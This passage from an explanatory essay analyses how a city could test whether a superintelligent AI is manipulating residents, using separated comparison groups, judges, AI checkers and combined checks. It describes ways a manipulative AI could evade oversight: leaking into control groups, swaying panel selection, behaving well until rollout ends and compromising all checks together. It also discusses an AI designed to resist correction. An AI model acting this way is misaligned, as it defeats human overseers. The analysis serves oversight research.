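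This subtraction is correct only if both groups would have moved by the same amount without the AI. Random selection makes that likely, because the groups then differ only by chance. It is less likely with volunteers, because people who volunteer to avoid an AI probably dislike it and might be slower to warm to it regardless of exposure. If the exposed residents would have moved 8 points on their own, the effect of exposure is only 9 points.

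The result also depends on what the city keeps away from the separated group. If separated residents still use the AI's ambulances, their 5 points include any gratitude for the faster service, and the other 12 come from the conversations. If they live in another town with human dispatchers, the 12 points also include the effect of the faster service. The first arrangement is more useful to the panel, which mainly wants to measure the AI's persuasion.

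Even so, the 12 points mix information with manipulation. Residents who talked to the AI may have learned true and relevant things. The city could test this with a third group that gets the same facts without the AI. Officials would pair each member with an exposed resident and, every month, send the member a plain printed list of the factual claims the AI had made to that resident. The results might look like this:

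| Group | Support before | Support after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the AI | 45% | 62% | 17 points |
| Got the same facts in print | 45% | 58% | 13 points |
| Got neither | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

Printed facts would then explain 8 of the 12 points. The other 4 could come from manipulation, but they could also come from the AI answering questions or from people paying more attention to a conversation than to a list. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, conversations changed more opinions than information cards did even when the researchers had told the model not to deceive anyone.

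The 8 points might also reflect manipulation. If the AI told each resident only the facts most likely to frighten them, the printed lists would repeat that selection and could manipulate the third group as well. The city could add a fourth group whose facts came from people on both sides of the debate. Somebody would also have to decide what belongs on the lists. "Ambulances took eleven minutes last year" is clearly a fact, but "You would be alone on the floor for eleven minutes" does more than inform, though it may also be true. The extra groups leave the panel with fewer points to explain, but the panel still has to decide whether the AI gained those points fairly.

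### How many people the city needs

The groups have to be large enough for the city to distinguish a real difference from chance. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means that if there is a real difference of a given size, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. When support is near 50%, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

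where *d* is the difference in support, written as a proportion. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a 12-point difference takes only about 270 people per group. Detecting 5 points takes about 1,570, and the 4 points between conversation and print would take about 2,450.

Leakage is AI influence that reaches the separated group indirectly. For example, a woman in that group may have a husband who talks to the AI every day and repeats its arguments at dinner. If leakage halves a 5-point difference to 2.5 points, the city needs about 6,270 people per group, roughly four times as many as without leakage, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

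If an AI's influence leaks into the separated group, the measured difference between that group and everyone else shrinks. A larger sample makes the smaller difference easier to detect but doesn't correct it. If leakage halved a 12-point difference, a city could measure the remaining 6 points very precisely and still underestimate the AI's influence. A manipulative AI would therefore benefit from reaching the separated group. Officials can correct for some leakage if they know how much there is. If they knew that 30% of the separated group secretly used the AI as much as everyone else did, they could divide the measured difference by 0.7. This correction wouldn't cover arguments that people heard secondhand.

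Separating whole neighborhoods would reduce leakage, because people would mostly talk to neighbors who were also separated. But it would require a larger sample, because neighbors tend to have similar opinions, so surveying one more of them adds less information than surveying someone from elsewhere. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people surveyed in each neighborhood and *ρ* measures how alike their opinions are, from 0 to 1.

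With 100 people per neighborhood and a *ρ* of just 0.02, the sample has to be about three times as large. The 1,570 people increase to about 4,700, and the 6,270 to about 18,700, or 187 neighborhoods per group. The two groups would then need 374 neighborhoods, so in a city of 120,000 each neighborhood would have only about 320 people. Most residents would have friends in the other group, and leakage would get worse again.

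Surveying more people in each neighborhood reduces the number of neighborhoods needed, but with the same *ρ*, detecting a 5-point difference always takes at least 32 per group. Comparing the city with a single AI-free village would provide much weaker evidence. If the village's only factory closed that year, nobody could separate the effect of the closure from the effect of having no AI.

### Populations separated by accident

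No government, AI company or research group appears to keep a population away from AI as a long-term comparison group, or to have published a detailed plan for doing so. The closest equivalents are control groups in experiments, such as the people who talked to a chatbot about travel while others discussed policy. These experiments usually last minutes or hours. The best evidence about longer separations comes from cases where a new medium happened to reach some places and not others.

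In *The Fox News Effect*, Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) studied the spread of the conservative channel Fox News, which cable companies added in about 20% of American towns between October 1996 and November 2000. Which towns got it seemed largely accidental once the researchers controlled for other differences between them. Using votes from 9,256 towns, they estimated that Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where it was available. This implies that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the researchers measured its audience.

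Nobody living in one of these towns would notice an effect of half a percentage point. To detect it by surveying randomly chosen individuals, researchers would need about 157,000 people per group, more than the city's whole population. DellaVigna and Kaplan could detect it because they had official votes from thousands of places. A single city couldn't provide data from that many places, but a country that introduced an AI town by town might.

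In East Germany, most people could watch West German television, but the signal didn't reach some areas, including the region around Dresden. Using formerly classified surveys, *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that East Germans who could watch Western television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime. They seem to have watched it mainly for entertainment. Many people had assumed that Western broadcasts undermined the communist government, and a panel that relied on the same intuition would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

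On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the ban lasted until late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing computer code, with users in Austria and France. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing finished software on a given day, usually only 2.4%, fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no clear change.

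Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on over 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison and reached a different conclusion. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate analysis, estimates that Italian users' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%.

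These estimates don't necessarily contradict one another, because the researchers measured different things in different groups. But someone who wanted to show that the ban was harmful, harmless or useful could find an estimate to quote. Even with a comparison group, a city would therefore need to choose its main measure in advance.

Italians also found ways around the ban. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and more Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky later called the evidence of evasion tentative. *Beyond Code* also shows searches for "VPN" rising during the ban and returning to their earlier level afterwards. Those searches came from the whole country, so they don't show how many programmers evaded the ban. Any evasion would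 make the ban's measured effect smaller than its true effect.

The ban didn't create an AI-free population even among people who obeyed it. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, and the chatbots Claude and Bard. None of these analyses measured political opinions, so they are better evidence about leakage than about persuasion.

A weak barrier can sometimes be enough to keep people apart. The 2023 paper describes an experiment in which Chen and Yang gave Chinese internet users tools for bypassing censorship. Access alone did not lead people to seek out more uncensored news, but their political beliefs changed when the researchers also encouraged them to read it. By contrast, when China suddenly banned Instagram, many users turned to tools for bypassing the ban. People may work harder to recover something they have lost than to get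 something they have never used. If so, the city should choose its separated group before residents get used to the AI.

### Separated people as judges

A comparison group can show how much the AI changed opinion, but not whether it did so fairly. The city might therefore ask the people kept apart from the AI to judge whether its methods were fair. They haven't spent a year getting used to those methods, so they may notice things that other residents now accept.

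If the city council picks these judges at the end of the year, an AI that has influenced the council could get it to pick the most trusting people. Drawing names by lot prevents this, but the list of names can still be biased. If most people on it volunteered because they distrust machines, the judges may condemn an honest AI. The city would do better to draw up the list before the AI starts, and to include people who were looking forward to using it.

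The judges then have to learn what happened. They could read the AI's conversations with residents, but those conversations may be what manipulated the residents. Reading someone else's conversation is probably less persuasive than taking part in it, but it could still influence the judges. An AI that expected judges to read its messages could also write them partly for the judges.

The city could limit each judge's exposure. If two judges read each of 1,000 conversations, and no judge reads more than 20, the city needs 100 judges. It should retire them afterwards because they have now been exposed, so ten years of annual checks would require 1,000 people. A judge who reads only 20 conversations may also miss a pattern that appears only across hundreds of them.

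Summaries would reduce the reading, but their framing could slant the verdict, and whoever writes them has probably lived with the AI. Courts deal with a similar problem by letting both sides present their case and sometimes isolating jurors from the news. The city could do the same, but if the AI has influenced the lawyers on both sides, they may agree to leave out the important point.

Using several briefings can help detect a slanted one. Two teams could prepare briefings without seeing each other's work, and the city could randomly assign judges to them. If 70% of judges with the first briefing find manipulation and only 30% with the second do, the verdict depends heavily on who wrote the briefing. Agreement between the two groups would offer only limited reassurance, since the AI could have influenced both teams in the same way.

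Judges may also misunderstand a world they haven't lived in. After five years, most residents might get a call from the AI every morning and find it as ordinary as an alarm clock, while separated judges might find the calls sinister. The judges might also miss real manipulation that depends on this habit. If the AI skipped the call whenever a resident had criticized it, the resident might feel punished, but a judge who had never received a call would see nothing wrong.

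This can cancel out much of the benefit of separation. Suppose the city again starts with a 30% suspicion of manipulation, and a manipulative AI has only a 5% chance of compromising separated judges. If they otherwise missed 20% of manipulation and raised a false alarm in 5% of honest cases, a clean verdict would lower the suspicion to about 10%. But if unfamiliarity with the city made them miss 40% and raise a false alarm in 20%, a clean verdict would lower it only to 19%. A clean verdict from a well-informed panel with the lower error rates but an even chance of being compromised would lower it almost as much, to 21%. An alarm from that panel would also be more useful, raising the suspicion to 77%, compared with 55% for the judges unfamiliar with the city.

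### Isolation and moral development

Dai objected in his 2018 post that isolation would limit people's moral development. People often learn that they are wrong by meeting someone who disagrees, or by living with the results of their beliefs. If the separated group had no contact with the rest of the city, it would avoid manipulation but also miss any real moral progress other residents made.

The group's own views might also drift. In a later exchange, Dai suggested that standards of reasoning can change the way clothing fashions do, because people partly use their beliefs to signal which group they belong to. He thought that competition between societies might have limited this drift, and that isolated communities could get steadily worse at reasoning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, saw little evidence that such decline is usually permanent. Without data that could settle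 the question, Dai guessed that humanity could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate well, while Christiano guessed about 20%.

Drift makes results from a comparison group harder to interpret. If separated and exposed residents differ by 20 points after ten years, the AI may have changed the exposed residents' views, or the separated residents' views may have drifted on their own. Keeping ten separated communities would help. If their support for AI authority ranged from 35% to 65%, the city would learn that people without AI don't all reach the same level of support.

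### Idealized judges in a simulation

Dai proposed a way to protect people while still letting their views change. He imagined running a copy of a person's whole brain on a computer, in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual world with other people. These "idealized humans" would face no strange situations before they were ready, and no outside AI could manipulate them. Designers would give an AI the goal of doing what such people would want after careful reflection.

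Nobody can run such a simulation, and Dai thought it would at first take too much computing power to be practical. He therefore suggested telling the AI that it could start by learning from real people, as the best available evidence of what the idealized ones would want. If somebody later corrupted the real people, the AI might by then be able to work out directly what the idealized people would want and stop relying on the real ones.

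Rohin Shah doubted that protected people would be good judges of a world they hadn't experienced. He mentioned the writer Christopher Hitchens, who called waterboarding acceptable but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. Christiano replied that idealized people could choose any experience they thought they needed, and Dai added that they could do so when they were ready. Shah withdrew the objection. But the reply helps real separated judges much less, because if they chose to live with the AI for a month to understand it, they would no longer be separated.

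Simulated people might also realize they were in a simulation and behave differently, or favor their own interests over those of people outside. Another commenter pointed out that a simulation that used little computing power might predict people inaccurately, and that the simulated people would be as easy to manipulate as anyone else if something reached them. A detailed simulation might be conscious, in which case its designers would have created people and confined them to a virtual world to use their opinions.

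The plan also makes the AI harder to correct. Dai wanted it to resist attempts by real people to change its basic goal, because all of them might have been corrupted in the same direction. This protects the goal if the designers got it right, but it also means the AI would resist people trying to fix a mistaken one. A manipulative AI could also make the same argument in bad faith, telling the city's residents that they had lost their judgment and that their idealized selves would approve of everything it had done. The residents would have no way to check, especially if the AI was running the simulation.

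Christiano's related proposal keeps real people in charge. He wants to separate deliberation, in which people work out what they want, from competition, in which they fight for money and power. AIs loyal to their owners would compete on their behalf and keep them safe, while the owners thought and talked at a human pace and changed themselves slowly, only when they felt ready. Once the owners had decided what they wanted, they would tell their AIs how to use whatever the AIs had gained. The exception is the most extreme version, in which the AI would work out what people want without asking any living person. Christiano expected people to accept that version only many years after it became possible.

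This is more attractive than a sealed community because people could still learn from one another. But they could also manipulate one another. Christiano acknowledged this and had no clean solution. Groups could deliberate apart for a long time, but some might turn hostile in the meantime and be hard to negotiate with afterwards. One reader thought small groups whose members trusted each other could still reason well, but worried that nobody outside would believe their conclusions. The city's separated judges might have the same trouble convincing residents who had come to like the AI.

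Another objection is that the AIs would have to keep consulting their owners, which would draw the owners back into the competition. In a strange enough situation, an owner may have no settled wishes for the AI to follow. Christiano also admitted that competition has some value as a check on foolish ideas, and that protecting everyone from it could protect those ideas too. The plan assumes that the AIs are already loyal to their owners, so a city that suspects its AI of manipulation can't rely on it to protect residents while they think.

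### Consent, fairness and guarding the boundary

Adults could agree to live without AI for a year if somebody told them what they would be giving up. They should also be free to leave, but departures can skew the results. Suppose a separated group starts evenly split on AI authority, and each year 20% of supporters leave to use the AI but only 5% of opponents do. After five years, support among those who remained would be about 30%, even if nobody had changed their mind. An official who compared this group with the rest of the city would overstate the AI's influence by 20 points. The city should therefore keep surveying the people who leave and count them in their original group. That removes the false difference, but leavers who use the AI then become a source of leakage.

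Children are a harder case because they can't give informed consent. A group that lasts for decades would need a new generation, and parents would be deciding that their children should grow up without tools that other children use at school. Some religious communities already make similar decisions about technology, but they differ from the rest of a city in so many other ways that they would make a poor comparison group.

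Separation may also seriously harm people. If the AI gets ambulances to patients two minutes faster, some people without it could die. Doctors sometimes stop a medical trial early when the new treatment is clearly better, and residents could reasonably demand that the separation end early for the same reason. The city can reduce the harm by giving separated residents the AI's services without letting them talk to it. But some jobs may come to require talking to the AI, and if the city compensates people for lost work, the poorest residents will be the most likely to agree to separation.

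A staggered introduction would share the burden more fairly. The city could give the AI to a fifth of its neighborhoods each year, choosing the order by lot, and compare those that had it with those still waiting. No one would wait more than four years. But the city would have nobody left to compare with in the fifth year, when it might most want to know about slow changes. An AI that understood the schedule could also behave well until the last neighborhood joined.

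Finally, somebody has to certify that the separated people are separate. Officials could test for leakage by giving exposed residents a made-up nickname for a new bus route, then checking how many separated residents know it. If a quarter of them do, other things the exposed residents have heard are probably reaching them too. If none of them do, the evidence for separation is weaker than the evidence for leakage would have been, because people are more likely to repeat a frightening claim about ambulances than a nickname for a bus route.

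The inspectors who guard the boundary will probably have talked to the AI themselves, though looking for phones in visitors' bags is a narrower task than judging fairness. But a nurse who visits the separated group every week can bring in opinions she formed while talking to the AI, and a bag search would not detect them.

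## AI systems as checkers, and combining imperfect checks

Human inspectors can read only a small share of what a superintelligence writes to a city in a year. A second AI could read all of it and compare what different residents received. It might notice, for example, that the first AI mentioned ambulance deaths mostly to people with heart trouble. The city could also save a copy of this checker in December and start each case from that copy, so that a year of reading the first AI's messages couldn't gradually lower its standards.

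The city would still need a reason to trust an AI checker. A copy of the suspect would be capable enough but would probably share its faults. An AI from a rival company might gain from a guilty verdict. An older, weaker AI might have a long record of good behavior but fail to understand what it was reading. If residents choose among these after a year of talking to the suspect, the suspect may have influenced their choice. Using an AI checker ends the regress only if the city has grounds for trusting it that don't depend on the residents' current judgment.

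### An equally capable defender

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai argued about AI checkers in the comments under *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In the story, Christiano imagines a future in which society handles AI more competently than he expects, but alignment is harder and the outcome is worse. He thought the AIs in the story could still protect people from manipulative messages. Dai asked how they could do that unless people cut themselves off from everyone except the humans and AIs they trusted.

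Christiano expected automated systems to read most messages before people did and tell them what effect each was meant to have. He argued that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. An attacker who drafts many messages and sends the one most likely to work has to predict how the reader will react to each, and an equally capable defender can make the same predictions. If a message would work for a reason the reader wouldn't endorse, the defender can block it or attach a warning. This conflicts with Dai's 2018 view that the attacker has the easier job.

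The defender also doesn't have to catch every message. Christiano imagined senders putting down a deposit or accepting legal liability for harm, so that an attacker would lose something whenever a defender caught it, even after the fact. The city could treat the AI's existing authority as the deposit. Even a checker with a 5% chance of catching each manipulative message, independently of the others, would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one of a hundred such messages.

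Christiano also gave a more formal argument. Let *X* be the judgment a person would reach after ideal deliberation, *X*′ the judgment she actually reaches, and *X*″ her own AI's best estimate of *X* after it sees *X*′. An attacker sends her a message to distort *X*′ and, through it, *X*″. If her AI has all the attacker's information, including the fact that the attacker sent the message, the attacker can't predictably push *X*″ in any direction. If the attacker could predict that the estimate would rise, her AI could predict it too and would already have raised its estimate.

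For example, suppose a woman's AI estimates a 50% chance that she would support wider authority for the city's AI after ideal deliberation. Left alone, she would say yes 80% of the time if that were her considered view and 20% of the time if it weren't. A yes therefore raises her AI's estimate to 80%, and a no lowers it to 20%. Now the city's AI sends her a frightening message, which raises those chances of a yes to 95% and 60%. If her own AI doesn't know about the message, its estimate rises to 66.5% on average. If it knows about the message and its effect, a yes raises the estimate only to 61% and a no lowers it to 11%. The estimate then still averages 50%, so the sender gains nothing and only makes her answer less informative.

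But the message still worked on the woman, who now says yes about 78% of the time instead of 50%. The argument protects her AI's estimate of what she would want, which helps the city only if somebody acts on that estimate instead of her vote. Few residents would want an AI to overrule their votes because it concluded that someone had misled them.

Christiano acknowledged a related complication: an AI that properly defers to a person does more than treat her judgment as evidence. He also conceded that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, and that the attacker may know things about other people that the defender doesn't.

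### Dai's replies

Dai imagined telling an AI to talk with Christiano, for years if necessary, to maximize the chance that he would adopt some moral theory and spread it to his friends. The messages would look like an ordinary conversation about what people ought to do. Christiano and his AI might both miss any philosophical error in the argument, because nobody has worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy.

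This reply shows a gap in the claim that attack and defense take similar skill. Predicting that an argument will persuade someone is different from knowing whether it should. Suppose the city's AI argues that it is wrong to let people die in order to keep humans in charge. A checker might correctly predict that 30% of readers will change their minds and still be unable to tell whether that would be manipulation or moral progress.

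Christiano answered that he had been thinking of people going about their ordinary business. He expected them to put off hard moral questions until the most dangerous period was over. Until then, their AIs could refuse to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. But he worried that people might instead keep arguing online about these questions and tell their AIs not to protect them. The city can't postpone the question, because it has to decide how much authority the AI should have.

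Dai also worried about what a working filter would do to honest people. He imagined one that modeled what an uncompromised Dai would say and treated anything unusual as a sign that an AI had compromised him. If he changed his mind through his own thinking, his AI might warn him that telling Christiano about it would increase his risk of being blocked. People would learn to say what the filters' models predicted, and moral progress would depend more on those models than on human thought. Christiano said he would rather have the defender assess the likely effects of a message than judge the speaker. But he agreed that, for the moral conversation Dai had in mind, his proposal would look much like Dai's filter.

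An early mistake in the filters could also become permanent. People would have to discuss how to fix it, but nobody could tell a good correction from an attempt to weaken the defenses. In the city, a resident who complains that the checker is too lenient may be right, or a rival AI may have persuaded her. Dai also feared that people might ask their AIs to protect their values from change when neither they nor the AIs could distinguish corruption from progress. Christiano accepted that a protected society might fail to develop as it wished, but thought this was mostly separate from the problem of aligning AI.

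He also conceded that a defender that knew what people ordinarily say could fairly soon detect an attacker that sends only remarks a human might naturally have made, if the attacker selects them to favor its conclusion. Suppose the attacker drafts four such remarks each time and sends the one that most favors its conclusion. Half of ordinary remarks favor the conclusion more than the median remark does, compared with 94% of the attacker's. Ten remarks in a row above the median would occur by chance in less than one in a thousand conversations, but in about half of the attacker's conversations.

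But the defender sees only the remarks the attacker sends. Christiano conceded that the defender might be unable to tell whether someone had selected those remarks or whether honest discussion leads to the conclusion they support. He thought this would matter only if the right answer depended on things other people knew and the defender didn't, or if people wanted their AI to defer to a discussion that included others. The city's debate meets the second condition, and probably the first.

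Christiano thought that protecting people from manipulation might be too hard for civilization to cope with, though not especially hard in principle, and he compared it to computer security. His argument is a good reason for the city to want a checker as capable as the suspect, but the city would still need a way to find one and know it was loyal. Dai's objections would remain even if the city had such a way.

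### Warning people while they talk

A less ambitious checker could warn residents during their conversations and leave the decisions to them. The warnings could help people notice manipulation or resist it, but researchers found in 2026 that the two don't always go together.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The researchers had scripted ten manipulative turns for the chatbot, including one in which it described a hotel much more warmly than a cheaper, better-rated one nearby. A separate AI model checked each exchange for manipulation. Two of the five groups saw a cartoon dog bark when the model detected any. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups got a briefing beforehand, and the last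 got no help.

Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted turns, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much manipulation they reported afterwards. Yet people who got the dismissible warnings followed the chatbot's steering in 53.7% of decisions, compared with 71.7% for those with no help. They also chose the worse hotel less often, at 13% compared with 50% for those with no help. No other group differed significantly from the one without help, including the group that had to write replies, which the researchers had expected to do best.

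Someone who has just seen a dog bark at a message may see no point in flagging it too, so people probably noticed more than they flagged. The warnings may also have made people warier of the chatbot in general, so the fall in compliance doesn't show that they became more discerning. With 30 people in each group, the study is too small to establish that dismissible warnings work better than the alternatives.

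The detector made many mistakes. It matched the script on about 80% of turns, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have matched it on 64%, because 18 of the 28 turns were scripted as harmless. About a third of its alarms came on turns with no scripted manipulation. The script is an imperfect standard, since the chatbot improvised its wording and sometimes left out the planned manipulation.

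*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested more accurate warnings on 488 participants. Everyone asked for advice from an agent that was secretly steering them toward a harmful belief. After the agent's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, this group also saw labels on its manipulative replies, and could open a label to read about the tactic and the hidden motive. On a 100-point scale, they moved 3.3 points toward the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 for the rest. They also rated the agent's advice as more biased and trusted its intentions less.

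The warnings had a smaller effect on people's willingness to act on the advice than on their opinion of the agent. Over the whole conversation, including the part before the notice appeared, people in this group didn't push back in about 40% of their messages, and they questioned the agent's motives in fewer than 5%. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers, so confidence again didn't indicate whether someone had been misled. Some of the difference in beliefs may also come from people's reluctance to admit being persuaded by a chatbot that had just been labeled manipulative. Because every participant talked to a manipulative agent, the study can't show how often such warnings would make people reject good advice from an honest one.

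The warnings were accurate because the researchers had instructed the manipulating agent to choose its tactic and motive before writing each reply, and the labels displayed those choices. The researchers had also tried to detect tactics from the conversation alone. Two of them labeled 100 replies, and their agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was at most about 0.11. By contrast, the two people who coded the *AI Watchdog* conversations reached 0.78 on whether a turn was manipulative, probably because the manipulation there was cruder.

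The DISARM experiment therefore suggests how much accurate warnings could help, but a city couldn't get them in the same way, because it would have to ask the AI system it suspects to report its own manipulation.

An AI with no wish to mislead could still be a poor judge of itself. Suppose a company asks its own models to rate how much of its research work they led. The models could all tend to overrate their part, and rating more tasks wouldn't correct this. People could estimate the error by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

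### A tool that hides its own corruption

Programmers faced a similar problem with compilers. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which computers run. Programmers often use one version of a compiler to produce the next.

Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how someone could exploit this. He altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen the alteration, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both whenever it translated its own source code. He could then delete both from the source code, where nobody would find them, and every later version would still contain them. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't entirely create themselves, and that it may matter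 more to trust the people who wrote it.

The city's December rules have the same weakness. If an AI changed how residents read them, the text would show no sign of it, and each panel could pass the altered reading on to the next.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a remedy from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Suppose programmers suspect a compiler, A, which is supposed to have produced itself from its own source code. They also have another compiler, T, which they have good reason to trust. The test has three steps:

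1. They use T to translate A's source code. This produces a new compiler that should behave like A, although its machine code will usually look different because T translates in its own way.
2. They use the new compiler to translate A's source code again.
3. They compare the result with the original A, bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with, it and the new compiler should translate the same source code identically, so the files should match. If A contains an alteration that is missing from its source code, the files won't match, because nothing would have led T to add it.

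A simpler test is to have A translate its own source code and see if it reproduces itself. Wheeler recommends doing this first because it shows whether the programmers have recorded everything they need. But a corrupted compiler can also pass this test, much as a compromised panel can review its own rulings and approve them all.

The remedy assumes only that T contains nothing that would affect the result of the test. Wheeler's longer account, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), allows T to be otherwise slow, defective or even malicious. The regress can therefore stop without a perfect compiler. An attacker could try to corrupt T as well, but Wheeler points out that every additional compiler the attacker alters increases the risk of discovery.

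This is encouraging for the city, because its second checker could have serious faults as long as it didn't share the one in question. A neighboring town might dislike machines and still judge well whether a form has the right date.

The analogy with human judgment soon fails, though. A suitable compiler always gives exactly the same output for the same input, so any mismatch shows that something is wrong with the compiler or the test. A mismatch between two people shows very little, because they can honestly disagree about whether a message exploits fear. People also have no source code, so nobody can rebuild the resident from her December statement and compare the result with who she is now. Finally, programmers may be able to find a second compiler that the attacker never touched, but the city may have no judges who understand the campaign and have escaped the AI's influence.

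Even a perfect match would show only that the source code and machine code correspond. Someone would still have to read the source code to find out whether it is harmful. Similarly, even if the city could prove that its panel judged exactly as it had in December, the December judgment might still have been poor.

An AI checker is more like a compiler than a human checker is, because the city can rerun a saved copy under the same conditions or have two teams build checkers separately. But if the checkers disagree about fairness, people will have to decide which one is right.

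### Three checks and one cause

All of the city's checks are imperfect, so it could combine several. For example, it could use a panel of residents, an AI checker and a group of outside judges, and widen the AI's authority only if all three find no sign of manipulation.

Suppose three checks each pass a manipulative AI 60% of the time. A panel would have this rate if it had a 50% chance of being compromised, always cleared the AI when compromised, and otherwise missed 20% of manipulation. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three pass the AI is 0.6³, or about 22%.

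Now suppose instead that one party has an even chance of compromising all three at once. Each check on its own still passes the AI 60% of the time, but all three pass it with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2³, or about 50%. This is a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail together because one party or fault reached them all. In general, if *s* is the chance of a shared compromise and *m* is the chance that an uncompromised check misses manipulation, the probability that *n* checks all pass the AI is

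*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ

Adding checks shrinks the second term but does not change *s*. The table again uses a starting suspicion of 30% and assumes that each check has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest AI.

| Number of checks | All pass a manipulative AI, if independent | All pass a manipulative AI, with a 50% chance of shared compromise | Chance of manipulation after all pass, if independent | Chance of manipulation after all pass, with a 50% chance of shared compromise |
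|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 36% | 52% | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | 22% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 8% | 50% | 4% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 50% | 0.4% | 26% |

If checks can all be compromised together, three clean verdicts are barely stronger evidence of an honest AI than one, and ten are weaker evidence than one. Ten honest checks would raise at least one false alarm about an honest AI 40% of the time, so ten clean verdicts make it more likely that someone has compromised the checks. A city that treated the ten verdicts as independent would put the chance of manipulation at 0.4% when it should be 26%.

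Partial independence can still help a lot. Suppose the city has three checks that the AI might compromise together, and replaces one with a check that the AI can't reach. Even if the replacement misses 60% of manipulation, the chance that all three pass a manipulative AI falls from 50% to 31%. If it misses 80%, the chance is still only 42%. By contrast, adding a fourth check to the original three would leave the chance at 50% if the new check misses manipulation only when it is compromised with the others. The city should therefore prefer a mediocre check that the AI can't influence to an excellent one that would fail along with the rest.

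The city wants the chance of manipulation to be below about 9% before it widens the AI's authority. If each check still passes a manipulative AI 60% of the time, but the chance of a shared compromise is 10%, four clean verdicts are just enough. If that chance is 20%, no number of checks is enough, because the chance of manipulation never falls below about 11%.

These figures assume that one alarm is enough to stop the city. With three checks, an honest AI would face at least one false alarm 14% of the time. Requiring two alarms would reduce this to under 1%. But a manipulative AI would then get through 65% of the time even if the checks were independent, more often than with a single check. Majority voting works well when most observers are sound and give correct answers, as in the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, but not when each check usually misses the manipulation. A better response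 to a single alarm would be to delay the decision and investigate.

### Testing for independence

To find out whether its checks are independent, the city needs to test them on cases where somebody knows the answer. Counting clean verdicts isn't enough, because an honest AI and a shared compromise can both produce them. The sealed specimen conversations that test the city's scorers could also test the checks, if they included enough manipulative ones. Suppose there are 200 of those, and each check misses 60% of them. If the checks are independent, all three should miss about 43 of the same conversations. If all three miss the same 100, they share a weakness.

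Checks can share a weakness because some cases are hard for everybody, even if the AI has done nothing to cause it. Suppose each check misses 90% of the conversations in the difficult half and 30% in the easy half. Each still misses 60% overall, but about 76 of the 200 conversations would get past all three even if nobody had compromised anything. The city should therefore run the test in December as well as a year later. If all three checks missed the same 76 conversations the first time and 110 the second, something has probably affected several of them during the year. The saved AI checker shouldn't have changed, so if it gives different answers to the same conversations, officials should find out whether somebody has altered the copy or how it is run.

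This test shows only how the checks handle old examples, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. A panel could recognize every old example and still excuse the city's AI because its members have grown fond of it. Officials could hide who wrote each conversation, but residents might still recognize the AI's style.

The city can also list everything each check relies on, including the people who run it, the company that built it, the texts it was trained on and the records it reads. Three AI checkers from three companies may not be independent, because they may have learned from much the same texts. If a panel, an AI checker and a group of outside judges all read conversations from one server, a fault in that server could mislead all of them. Officials can remove some of these connections and test others. For instance, residents could keep their own copies of their conversations,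 and officials could compare a random sample with the server's copies. Wheeler's exact comparison works well here, because two copies of the same message should be identical whether or not anyone thinks the message is fair.

No such test can measure the chance that a superintelligence could compromise every check at once, because the city has no earlier cases to count. Someone has to estimate it from how the checks are built. If the panel, the builders of the checker and the officials who appoint the outside judges all talk to the same AI every day, the city has little basis for an estimate as low as 10%. That estimate would be easier to justify if one check used sealed records, another used judges from a town without the AI, and a third used software that people had finished and tested before January.
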